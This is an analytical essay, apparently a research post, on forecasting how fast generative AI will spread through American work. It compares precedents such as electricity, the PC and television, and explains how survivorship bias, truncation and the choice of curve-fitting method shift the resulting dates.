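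Few workers resemble that average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 55 per cent do not use AI regularly, while a third use it at least monthly and save an hour a week or more. The 9 per cent who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. These figures imply an average saving across all workers of at least 2.4 per cent of a 40-hour week, or about an hour, which is slightly more than Harvard's estimate.

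Both estimates depend on what workers believe, and the programmers in METR's trial misjudged how much AI had helped them.

If workers turned all the saved time into extra output, Harvard's figure would mean about 2 per cent more output per hour, or 0.6 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release. American productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so the gain would be easy to miss in official statistics. Lazer and colleagues found signs that employers claim part of the saved time. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66 per cent of workers say their employer now expects more work from them, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people use it.

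The redesign of work is the hardest stage of adoption to measure, and it mattered most in the factories David studied. The closest figure comes from a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed adults, in which Epoch AI asked whether AI now does all or nearly all of a task that workers or their teams used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks. Analysing data was the most common, at 7.1 per cent. Handing over a task goes further than casual chatbot use, but a team can do it and leave the rest of its work unchanged, so 20 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share whose work has been redesigned.

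### Widespread but shallow

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued for measuring adoption by hours of use. The best-known figure at the time was that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024. They objected that most of these people used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, and they put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They added that the comparison with the PC leaves out both hours of use and the high price of a computer, so AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC did.

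The first point is right, and anyone who uses the 40 per cent in an economic forecast has to account for it. The second is possible but unproven, because Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for the hours people spent on computers in the 1980s. A typist may well have worked at a terminal all day.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a newer St. Louis Fed working paper by Bick and colleagues, also finds that adoption lacks depth, describing it as "widespread but shallow". The survey asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they regularly did, and which of those AI had helped with. People use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

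Many people who do not use AI for a task have counterparts elsewhere who do, which suggests that the tool's ability is often not the obstacle, although nominally the same task can differ a great deal between jobs. Bick and colleagues also tested the scores researchers use to predict which occupations AI will affect. Depending on the score, these explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in adoption between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in their jobs tended to use it more.

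People who expect fast effects have two replies. One is that depth of use is rising quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures the output of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations, in tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes its answers. Output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew almost fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers.

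Use sped up in early 2026 at organisations that had joined at quite different times. If each organisation had been moving along its own learning curve, the newest customers should have lagged behind the oldest. Chatterji and colleagues think something affected all customers at once. A better product could be the cause, which would support the view that improvements in AI reach existing users quickly.

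However, more tokens do not mean proportionally more work. A model that writes longer answers raises the count even if nobody does anything new with them. The study also does not measure output, and all five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. They conclude cautiously that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment".

The most extreme case of rising depth is inside OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, the use of coding agents by the company's researchers, valued at the prices outside developers pay, has recently doubled about every month. These researchers are among the least typical workers in the economy, though AI companies are among the adopters that Alexander thinks matter most.

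The other reply is that surveys miss AI that runs inside other software. Southern reports that 60 per cent of American adults read AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, while only about half use chatbots. At work the gap could be larger. If a program sorts a company's invoices overnight by calling a model, no employee spends any hours using AI, and the 5.3 per cent does not change. Chatterji and colleagues also miss such programs, because they count only ChatGPT Enterprise. Appel, McCrory and colleagues found in 2025 that about 77 per cent of businesses' use of Claude through their own software was automation, where the model does the task with little human involvement, compared with about half of use on the Claude chat site.

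The measurements do have this gap, but nobody knows how big it is. The gap is smaller at the highest stage of adoption, because output that software produces overnight still counts towards productivity.

Counting hours instead of workers can move a forecast by years. Suppose both shares will eventually reach 100 per cent on S-curves with a takeover time of 15 years, which is roughly the pace at which use at work grew up to May 2026. Hours, at 5.3 per cent, would be about eight and a half years behind workers, at 40.5 per cent. If only half of all work hours will ever involve AI, the gap is six years.

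The share of hours may be growing at quite a different pace, and the data barely constrain it. The rise to 5.3 per cent implies a takeover time of about 20 years if the share was 3.5 per cent in August 2024, the top of Narayanan and Kapoor's range, but under 4 years if it was 0.5 per cent.

### Households, people and horsepower

Adoption figures depend on the unit counted as well as the stage of adoption. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* says that 57 per cent of Americans had used AI tools, but the Census Bureau survey it cites, from June 2025, asked whether anyone in the respondent's household had done so. If every household had two adults whose habits were unrelated, 34 per cent of adults using AI would be enough to produce that result. Couples tend to have similar habits, so the true share of adults was probably higher than 34 per cent, but the 57 per cent cannot be compared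 directly with results from a survey of individuals.

The same mismatch occurs in payments data. PNC counted its own customers, but CBS News reported the result as a share of "all U.S. households". Epoch AI acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of ChatGPT with household technologies.

Firms are a third unit for measuring adoption. Chatterji and colleagues found that the median listed American company with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for other listed companies. Larger adopters also used it less per employee. Counting firms therefore understates how many people work somewhere that has bought AI, while counting those employees overstates how much they use it.

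Electricity shows how large the effect can be over a whole technology's history. In the next table, the dates for factories come from Devine's figures on motor capacity, and those for homes come from the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, which records the share of homes with electric service. Most of the dates are estimates that fall between two recorded years.

| Unit | Reached 10% | Reached 50% | Years from Pearl Street (1882) to 50% |
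|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower driving factory machines | 1903 | 1918 | 36 |
| All homes | 1908 | 1924 | 42 |
| Farm homes | 1930 | 1945 | 63 |

Electricity took 36, 42 or 63 years to reach 50 per cent adoption, depending on the unit counted, but the rise from 10 to 50 per cent took 15 or 16 years in every case. Farms started later, but once power lines reached them, adoption there rose about as fast as it had in cities. The 15-year figure is the better precedent for how quickly AI spreads among people who can already get it, because the 63 years include the wait for power lines, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection already has access to AI.

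The rows also measure different things. The figures for homes count any home with electricity, even one with a single light bulb. The factory figures measure horsepower, so a factory that only had electric light added nothing to them. The nearest equivalent to horsepower for AI is the share of work hours spent using it. By that measure, AI in 2026 is at 5 per cent, where factory electricity was in 1899, twenty years before the productivity boom. By the share of people who use it at all, about 60 per cent, AI is where electricity in homes was around 1927, when the boom was well under way.

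## Which technologies are in the sample: survivors, failures and the speeding-up trend

Electricity, radio, television and the internet spread at different speeds at first, but most American households ended up with all of them. A forecaster who predicts AI's spread from such cases assumes that AI will spread widely and estimates only when. This is survivorship bias, the error of sampling only technologies that succeeded, and it affects the two kinds of evidence that AI forecasters use most.

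One kind of sample is a list of general-purpose technologies, such as the 16 that Baily and colleagues compare with AI. Economists call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread through much of the economy, so these lists can't include failures.

The other is the chart of household technologies. The best-known one, by the graphic designer Nicholas Felton, appeared in the *New York Times* alongside Cox and Alm's op-ed *You Are What You Spend* (2008). It shows the share of American households with the telephone, the car, the refrigerator and a dozen or so other technologies over the twentieth century. The curves get steeper from left to right, and the title says that consumption spreads faster today.

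The chart's data are hard to check. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) traces it to a 1997 report by Cox and Alm for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which cites its sources only vaguely. Another version of the chart gives its source as "Authors' calculations". The blog post uses data from Our World in Data instead and finds them similar. But Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) lists Felton's chart among its sources, so the two are not fully independent.

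Readers can also change the trend by choosing which technologies to plot. In *A brief history of technology*, Desjardins shows one version of the Our World in Data chart without smartphones, tablets and the internet, and another without many of the older technologies. In the second, nearly every curve rises steeply. Tablet computers, for example, went from almost no households to half of them in about five years.

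### What the charts leave out

None of the technologies in this table reached 70 per cent of its potential users.

| Technology | Launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1950s | Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9% |
| Electric carving knife | 1964 | A third of American households owned one by 1971, but most people stopped using it |
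| Picturephone, AT&T's video telephone | 1970 | It attracted a few hundred subscribers, and AT&T gave up within a few years |
| Concorde, a supersonic airliner | 1976 | Two airlines flew 14 of them, and the last flight was in 2003 |
| 3D television | 2010 | The last big manufacturers stopped making it by 2017 |

Including failures lowers the chance of wide adoption below 100 per cent and leaves the average adoption lag undefined, because some technologies are never widely adopted. In an invented example, companies launch ten technologies. Six reach 70 per cent of households after 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 years, and four never do. Half of the six successes get there within 20 years, but it takes 30 years for half of all ten to do so. A forecaster who looks only at the successes would give a new technology a 50 per cent chance of reaching 70 per cent of households within 20 years, when the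 correct figure is 30 per cent.

Seymour Fox told Kahneman what share of textbook teams had never finished and how long the others had taken, and a forecaster needs both numbers.

Even products that succeed in rich countries often stall elsewhere. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016), in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?*, followed 15 consumer durables, such as microwave ovens and mobile phones, in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010. They estimated a ceiling on ownership for each of 848 product-country pairs, and only 381 of the ceilings were compatible with half of households ever owning the product. In India, no product in the data went from 1 to 50 per cent of households.

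Some products that later fail spread quickly at first. The electric knife reached a third of American homes in about seven years. The blender took three times as long, but far more homes have one today. Reaction Wheel explains that people already had sockets and liked electric gadgets, so they readily bought the electric knife, then found that an ordinary knife was better. Fast early adoption is therefore weak evidence that a product will last.

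Generative AI has already passed the point where these products stalled. About 60 per cent of working-age Americans use it, whereas the knife reached a third of households, so a forecaster can treat chatbots as a technology that has survived its early years. The failures are more relevant to forecasts of things AI has not yet done. Harvard University estimates that workers spend only about 5 per cent of their hours using generative AI, and AI that does whole jobs unattended would be a new product that could also stall. If a forecaster uses the history of electricity to predict that AI will do most office work by 2045, that date assumes that AI will eventually do most office work.

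### Epoch AI's trend line

Epoch AI also used Felton's chart, which it credits to Felton and Karl Hartig, in the most explicit attempt to predict AI's spread from past technologies. It measured how long each technology took to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of American households, then fitted a line for each level to see whether those times had changed with launch date.

The time to reach 70 per cent adoption fell from about 40 years for a technology launched in 1900 to about 17 years for one launched in 2000. Extending the trend lines to a 2022 launch gives 8 years to reach 10 per cent, 10.5 to reach 30, 12 to reach 50 and 13 to reach 70. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10 per cent of Americans in just under two years and 30 per cent about six months later.

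Epoch AI kept only the technologies that had passed all four levels by 2005, when its data end. It acknowledges that this creates a selection bias, since some products, such as waffle irons, are never bought by everybody, but says the bias does not substantially change its conclusions.

That is right for its main conclusion, that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Leaving out failures and slow starters raises the speed that AI is compared against. The conclusion also doesn't depend on adoption speeding up over time. The time to reach 10 per cent did not fall over the century, and the fitted line slopes slightly upwards, so the 8-year prediction is close to a plain average of past cases. The prediction for the climb from 10 to 30 per cent, which does not depend on the start date, is 2.5 years, compared with about half a year for ChatGPT.

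AI will probably reach 70 per cent adoption in less than the predicted 13 years too. If use among working-age adults continues along the S-curve implied by its growth from August 2024 to May 2026, it will reach 70 per cent in spring 2027, about four and a half years after ChatGPT's release. This compares people with households and assumes that everybody will eventually use AI, but the gap is so large that some error from both would not close it.

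The selection matters much more if a forecaster uses the trend itself, for example to predict how fast a product launched in 2035 will spread. A straight line through spread times of 40 years in 1900 and 17 in 2000 reaches zero around 2074, so the fall must slow at some point. The fall may also be partly an artefact of which technologies had finished spreading by 2005.

Epoch AI mentions one technology that its rule excluded, the internet, which fewer than 70 per cent of homes had when the data ended. The internet reached 70 per cent around 2010, 15 years after it opened to commercial use in 1995, or 19 years after the web became public. The trend line gives 18 or 19 years, so adding the internet would barely move it.

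The Census Bureau found a computer in 62 per cent of households in 2003, so the PC had probably not reached 70 per cent by 2005. Counting from 1981, that is 24 years, and on the trend it should have taken 21. The dishwasher was slower still, and was in roughly six homes in ten after several decades on the market. Leaving out slow technologies like these makes the trend line steeper.

### How a cut-off date creates a trend

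The loss of slow recent cases, called truncation, can make adoption appear to speed up even if nothing has changed. Suppose companies launch two technologies at the start of every decade, one that takes 15 years to reach 70 per cent of households and one that takes 45, and the data end in 2005.

| Launch | Fast technology reaches 70% | Slow technology reaches 70% | Average in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
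| 1940 | 1955 | 1985 | 30 years |
| 1950 | 1965 | 1995 | 30 years |
| 1960 | 1975 | 2005 | 30 years |
| 1970 | 1985 | 2015, missing | 15 years |
| 1980 | 1995 | 2025, missing | 15 years |
| 1990 | 2005 | 2035, missing | 15 years |
| 2000 | 2015, missing | 2045, missing | no data |

The average lag halves between the 1960 and 1970 launches, although the technologies are the same in each decade. If the pattern goes back to 1900, a straight line fitted to all the finished cases falls from 33 years in 1900 to 18 in 2000, compared with a fall from 40 to 17 in Epoch AI's line.

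The resemblance depends on the invented numbers, so it does not show that Epoch AI's trend is an illusion. Electricity and the telephone did take decades to reach most homes. But the example shows that the cut-off alone can produce a fall of this size, and that readers can't tell from a plot of finished cases how much of the fall comes from the cut-off.

Sood and Van den Bulte avoid the problem by using hazard rates. A hazard rate is the share of technologies that reach a level in a given year, out of those that had not yet reached it. A technology that is still spreading when the data end is included up to that point. In the example, half of the technologies reach 70 per cent at age 15 in every decade from 1900 to 1990, so the hazard rate at that age stays the same and the false trend disappears.

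Truncation can also affect research on AI. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, counted how many scientific papers used each of 62 language models each year. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and then declines as better models replace it. Models released in 2019 peaked after 4 years and those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. The time to peak was 27 per cent shorter with each later release year.

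Trišović's data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could not have shown a peak at age four. She excludes models whose use was still rising, but at least 57 of the 62 had already peaked, so the exclusion alone can't explain much of the trend. She also reports that the trend holds when she requires a minimum age. The estimates for the newest models are still fragile, because she finds each peak by fitting a quadratic curve to annual counts. A model from 2023 has only three counts, and a quadratic can pass exactly through any three points.

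### Is adoption really speeding up?

Some people have based very large forecasts on the idea that adoption is speeding up. *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014) presents a chart of ever-faster adoption that uses data from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the acceleration to continue until human and machine intelligence merge around 2045. The Vox chart that Gizmodo criticised for its start dates also used Kurzweil's data.

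Many older technologies spread quickly. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* reports that television went from 8 per cent of American homes in 1950 to 59 per cent in 1954. The PC spread far more slowly than radio or television, according to Reaction Wheel.

| Technology | From 10% to 25% of households | From 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
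| PC | 9 years | 15 years |

The curves on the right of Felton's chart may be steeper because the products changed. Observational Epidemiology (2012), a statistics blog, argues that big, expensive appliances such as the dishwasher have always spread slowly, and that the newer entries on the chart tend to be smaller. The blogger adds that the Depression and the Second World War held back purchases in the 1930s and 1940s, and that older products often had to wait for power lines. He estimates that radio took about a decade to reach almost everybody in homes that already had electricity.

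In *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, Van den Bulte (2000) tested this kind of explanation statistically, using data on 31 electrical household goods sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. He fitted a logistic curve to each product to get its takeover time. The takeover time was 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 per cent of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5 per cent in 1980. Diffusion speed therefore doubled in 34 years, or grew by about 2 per cent a year.

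Van den Bulte then added other variables to the model. Rising incomes, unemployment, demographic change and product type explained almost all the differences in speed, and no trend over time remained. On this evidence, households bought new products faster in 1980 because they were richer and the products were different.

Extending the 2 per cent growth rate from 1980 to 2022 would give a takeover time for AI of about 3 years. If the trend came from incomes and products, the forecast would instead depend on how incomes have changed since 1980 and which earlier products AI resembles. It would be 6.9 years if neither incomes nor the type of product had changed.

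Estimates of speed also depend on the estimated ceiling. The growth in generative AI use from August 2024 to May 2026 implies a takeover time of about 11 years if everybody will eventually use it, but only 6.6 years if the ceiling is 75 per cent. Sood and Van den Bulte warn that estimating ceilings from short data series tends to bias estimates of speed. They worry that, because recent products have the shortest series, this bias makes acceleration look stronger than it is. The 2000 study also estimated its ceilings from the data, so some of the doubling may be an artefact.

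### Later tests

Researchers have since looked beyond the United States. *Investigating International New Product Diffusion Speed* (Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar, 2012) covers CD players, camcorders, home computers and mobile phones in 31 countries between 1980 and 2004. Its model allowed the speed of a product's spread to change over the product's life. According to Sood and Van den Bulte's review, the study found no uniform acceleration.

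Their own study is the broadest test. They measured time from when a product reached 1 per cent of a country's households, because launch dates are often unreliable. Three earlier studies had dated the American launch of the microwave oven up to 11 years apart. They then estimated the chance each year that a product would reach 10 per cent, and separately 50 per cent, controlling for differences between products and between countries.

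The later study concludes that adoption accelerated, especially after 2000, and more so for reaching 50 per cent than for reaching 10 per cent. Income growth did not fully explain the acceleration. This appears to contradict the 2000 study, but that study's data ended in 1996, before the period when the later study found the clearest acceleration.

The evidence for a speed-up in the time to 10 per cent is weaker than the headline result suggests. When Sood and Van den Bulte accounted for how long each product had been spreading, the acceleration to 10 per cent disappeared in their simplest models, while the acceleration to 50 per cent remained in nearly all of them. Epoch AI's lines show the same pattern, with no speed-up in the time to 10 per cent and a large one in the time to 70 per cent, although its data cover a different period and only one country.

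The best evidence for acceleration comes from the middle of the S-curve, when a product spreads from its first buyers to the majority. AI's most impressive lead over earlier technologies came at the start, where there is little sign of a long-run trend. A general acceleration therefore does not explain ChatGPT's first two years. Features of the product explain them better. Reaction Wheel applies the sociologist Everett Rogers's view that people adopt a product faster if it is clearly better than the alternative, fits their habits, and is simple, easy to try and easy to see others using. ChatGPT did well on all five.

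The same blog suggests that adoption speed rises and falls in waves. Early electrical products had to wait for power stations and common standards, but later ones could use what was already there. When the video recorder appeared, households only had to plug it in. The PC arrived at about the same time but belonged to a new wave, and it spread slowly. Comin and Hobijn's finding that newer technologies reach countries sooner is not direct evidence against this, because it concerns when a technology arrives rather than how fast it then spreads.

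If the wave theory is right, a forecaster has to decide which wave AI belongs to. A chatbot on a phone looks like a late product of the computer wave, because the networks, devices and habits it relies on already exist. AI that takes over whole jobs may need new rules, new ways of organising work and much more computing capacity, which would put it at the start of a wave. But the theory fits only a few cases, and loosely, and nobody can tell when a wave has ended until well afterwards.

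All these studies are about products people buy for their homes. Even a firm finding that adoption of these products is speeding up would be weak evidence about how fast companies reorganise around a new technology.

### Technologies that societies chose not to use

Some technologies stall because people decide against them. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody stood to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. The group has investigated three of these cases in detail.

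Geoengineering would cool the planet by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

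Nuclear power is the most useful of the three for forecasters because it had already spread widely before it stalled. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and costs stopped falling. AI Impacts says that safety oversight has increased the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. Adoption also varies by country. France gets around two thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987. A forecaster in 1970 could have predicted the adoption lag correctly for one of these countries and been wrong about the other.

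The incentives to pursue some of these technologies may have been weak. AI Impacts notes that much of the benefit would have gone to the public and not to the companies or officials making the decisions, which it considers the biggest reason to question its own cases. The group also found its cases by looking for technologies that people had resisted. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) gives a longer list that includes airships, genetic engineering of humans and fracking in some countries, most of which AI Impacts has not investigated. Because the list contains only refusals, it can't be used to estimate how often societies refuse a technology, and a chart of successes can't be used to estimate how often technologies succeed for the same reason. Estimating either rate would take a sample drawn up when the technologies were new.

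AI Impacts expects that social norms can constrain AI too, but sees reasons for pessimism. Norms against geoengineering worked by discouraging research while the field was small, whereas AI already has many researchers and companies that expect to profit from it. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

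Resistance could also have different effects on when AI capabilities arrive and when they change the economy. Limits on the use of nuclear power slowed its improvement, because fewer plants were built. AI Impacts is unsure whether this would happen with AI, because developers may be able to build much more capable systems without deploying them widely. If they can, public opposition could delay AI's economic effects by decades, or prevent some of them, without much changing when the capabilities arrive.

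## How far a forecast moves when the reference class changes

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a quarter of all working hours in the United States will involve generative AI. Harvard University put the share at 5.3 per cent in August 2026. The forecaster assumes that use will follow a logistic curve and level off at 50 per cent of hours. That ceiling is a guess, and the forecast is meant only to illustrate how much each choice matters.

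### From a precedent to a date

To find the wait, take the share of hours that use has already reached, divide it by the share still to go before the ceiling, and take the natural logarithm. On a logistic curve that logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and by ln 81, or 4.39, over one takeover time. In August 2026 the ratio was 5.3 to 44.7, which gives −2.13. At 25 per cent of hours the ratio is 25 to 25, which gives zero. Use therefore has to climb 2.13 out of the 4.39:

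wait = (2.13 / 4.39) × D = 0.485 × D

A takeover time of 5 years gives a wait of 2.4 years and a date in early 2029. A takeover time of 15 years gives a date in late 2033, and one of 40 years gives early 2046.

Past technologies cover this whole range. Most records don't give a takeover time, but one can be calculated from the logistic curve if the technology ends up in every home or factory. The climb from 10 to 50 per cent then takes half the takeover time, from 10 to 75 per cent takes three quarters of it, and from 1 to 70 per cent takes about 1.24 times the takeover time. According to Epoch AI, the telephone took about six decades to go from zero to 70 per cent of American homes. The other rows use the household and factory records described earlier, and the tablet and telephone rows treat "almost none" as 1 per cent.

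| Precedent | Record | Takeover time | AI reaches 25% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet computer, homes | Almost none to 50% in about 5 years | about 5 years | early 2029 |
| Television, homes | 10% to 75% in 9 years | 12 years | mid-2032 |
| Radio, homes | 10% to 75% in 12 years | 16 years | spring 2034 |
| Electric motors, factory horsepower | 10% in 1903, 50% in 1918 | 30 years | early 2041 |
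| Electricity, homes | 10% in 1908, 50% in 1924 | 32 years | early 2042 |
| PC, homes | 10% to 75% in 24 years | 32 years | early 2042 |
| Telephone, homes | Almost none to 70% in about 60 years | about 48 years | late 2049 |

The PC and household electricity give the same forecast date, although people usually cite the PC as the fast precedent and electricity as the slow one. The PC looks fast in comparisons that start with office workers in 1984. Once a tenth of homes had a PC, it spread through the rest about as slowly as electric light had.

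The forecast is about how much of an activity runs on a new technology, and only the factory row measures that. The other rows count homes that owned at least one device. The factory is therefore the best match in this respect, and it gives 2041, or an earlier date if AI needs less construction than electric motors did.

### The other choices

The next table starts from the forecast with a takeover time of 15 years, which gives late 2033, and changes one assumption at a time.

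| Assumption changed | Earlier date | Later date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 5 years: early 2029 | 40 years: early 2046 | 17 years |
| Milestone | 10% of hours: early 2029 | 40% of hours: summer 2038 | 9.5 years |
| Level in August 2026 | 10.6% of hours: early 2031 | 2.65% of hours: mid-2036 | 5.4 years |
| Ceiling | 100% of hours: autumn 2032 | 30% of hours: spring 2037 | 4.7 years |

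The levels for August 2026 are double and half Harvard's figure, to allow for errors in what workers report.

The ranking depends partly on how widely each assumption varies, but the takeover time still has the largest effect when each assumption changes by the same factor. Doubling the takeover time from 15 years to 30 delays the milestone by 7.3 years. Doubling the level in August 2026 brings the milestone forward by 2.8 years, and doubling the ceiling brings it forward by 1.2 years.

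A longer takeover time also magnifies every other error. Halving the 2026 level adds less than a year to the forecast if the takeover time is 5 years and almost seven years if it is 40, so an accurate starting level matters much more when diffusion is expected to be slow.

The ceiling comes last in the table only because the table stops at 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, use never reaches a quarter of hours, whatever precedent the forecaster picks. A ceiling of 20 per cent is not absurdly low, since it would mean that the average worker eventually spends a day a week working with AI, almost four times as much as now. It would fit a world in which people consult AI often but still do most of the work themselves. The exact ceiling hardly matters when it is well above the milestone, but it has a large effect when it is close. At 26 per cent, with the same takeover time of 15 years, the date is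 already 2042.

Changing the unit of adoption can turn a forecast into something that has already happened. More than 25 per cent of workers were using generative AI at work by August 2024. The share of businesses using AI reached 25.0 per cent in the Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A headline that AI will reach "25 per cent adoption" could therefore refer to an event years ago, last month or in the 2040s.

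### When the capability date matters more than the lag

The forecast so far is based on the assumption that today's kind of AI can eventually reach half of all working hours. If so, the necessary capability already exists, and the only uncertainty is how long the lag will be.

Suppose instead that use of present systems will level off at 20 per cent of hours, and that only AI that can learn a job unaided would raise the ceiling to 50 per cent. The milestone then can't be reached until that capability arrives. Two dates for its arrival cover much of the range of expert opinion. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026, so by 2030 at the latest. The median in the survey of AI researchers was 2047. The table assumes that existing AI keeps spreading towards 20 per cent until the new capability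 arrives at the start of 2030 or 2047, and that the takeover time stays the same afterwards.

| Takeover time | Capability arrives in 2030 | Capability arrives in 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2030 | 2047 |
| 15 years | 2034 | 2048 |
| 40 years | 2046 | 2054 |

With a takeover time of 5 years, the forecast is nearly the same as the capability date, so the choice between electricity and the tablet is irrelevant and the argument should be about AI research. Patel's view that capable AI would spread through firms almost at once belongs in this row. With a takeover time of 40 years, a 17-year delay in the capability pushes the milestone back by only 8 years.

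The lag matters most if the capability arrives soon. Moving from the fastest takeover time to the slowest adds 16 years if the capability arrives in 2030, but only 7 if it arrives in 2047. By 2047 the older tools would have had two decades to spread, so even on the slow curve AI would already be used in about 15 per cent of hours.

This suggests that two people who both expect AGI around 2030 should argue about diffusion, while two who both expect quick diffusion should argue about the capability date. The second pair should also check that they mean the same thing by that date, because Sarma and colleagues note that changing how a survey frames the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is the same.

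### Curves that look alike

Fitting a curve to AI's own data instead of using precedents doesn't work yet. The next table shows three S-curves that all pass through 5.3 per cent of hours in August 2026 and are growing at the same rate then.

| Ceiling | Takeover time | Aug 2024 | Aug 2026 | Aug 2028 | Aug 2031 | Aug 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.3 years | 3.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
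| 50% | 15 years | 3.1% | 5.3% | 8.8% | 17.0% | 34.5% |
| 100% | 15.9 years | 3.1% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 18.2% | 47.1% |

In August 2024 the curves differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for a survey of a few thousand workers to detect. Two years from now they will still be within half a point of one another. By 2036 one curve shows AI used in nearly half of all working hours, while another remains below a fifth.

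The table understates the uncertainty in these forecasts because it treats the present growth rate as known. With a ceiling of 50 per cent, use would reach 25 per cent of hours in spring 2028 if we take the low end of Narayanan and Kapoor's range for August 2024, and at the start of 2036 if we take the high end.

Marketing researchers ran into this problem long ago, because companies want to know, while a product is still new, how many people will eventually buy it. Their standard tool is the Bass model, in which a fraction p + qF of the remaining eventual adopters adopt the product each year. The term p represents adoption on people's own initiative, q is the strength of imitation, and F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. A third unknown, m, is the eventual number of adopters. If p is tiny, the result is almost exactly the logistic curve, and q corresponds to ln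 81 / D.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the model to twelve innovations as later data came in. For each 10 per cent rise in observed adoption, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent and the estimate of imitation fell by about 10 per cent. The estimated ceiling was often close to the last observed level of adoption, so the fits repeatedly implied that the product had nearly finished spreading.

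They then simulated data from the Bass model itself, so the model was correct by construction, and the estimates still drifted. In realistic conditions the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20 per cent and overestimate the imitation coefficient by 30 per cent, because the data held too little information to estimate three unknowns. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, had fewer points or stopped further below the ceiling. For six innovations they tried making the model more flexible, which increased the drift.

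In the AI illustration, those two errors partly cancel. If the true ceiling is 50 per cent and the true takeover time is 15 years, the biased fit has a ceiling of 40 per cent and a takeover time of about 11.5 years. It predicts that use will reach 25 per cent of hours in late 2032, only a year too early. But it also wrongly predicts that use will never reach 45 per cent. An early fit may therefore be tolerable for dating a milestone in the middle of the curve but useless for predicting how far AI use will eventually spread.

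Forecasters can't just add a fifth to every ceiling, either. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the drift can run in the opposite direction, depending on whether the curve is skewed towards early or late adopters, and nobody knows the skew until most people have adopted. Estimates from the Bass model also tend to be very inaccurate until new adoption has peaked, which happens at or a little before the midpoint of the curve. In the illustration the midpoint is 25 per cent of hours, so the fit would become reliable only at about that level, too late to help the forecaster.

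### A projection from 2025

In 2025 Epoch AI made a forecast of this kind using data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses and can therefore see which of its customers pay for AI. Technology and finance firms are overrepresented among those customers, so Epoch AI reweighted the figures to match the mix of American businesses. The share paying for AI was approaching 40 per cent at the time. A fitted S-curve, which Epoch AI called naive, reached about 80 per cent by 2028.

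The share has risen a lot since. Ramp reports that 55.9 per cent of its customers paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 points in a year. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives 56.8 per cent for October. Ramp has revised its method in the meantime, but this barely affects the comparison. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* implies 43.9 per cent for September 2025 under the old method, and the new method gives 43.8.

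The projection is roughly a year too fast if "by 2028" means the start of that year, and about right if it means the end. Reaching 80 per cent by the start of 2028 would take a rise of about 1.7 points a month from October 2026, compared with an average of 1.0 over the past year. An S-curve through the two September figures, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, gives about 70 per cent at the start of 2028 and 79 per cent at the end. The published Ramp figures also make the projection look slightly better than it is, because they cover Ramp's own customers without Epoch AI's correction for their industries.

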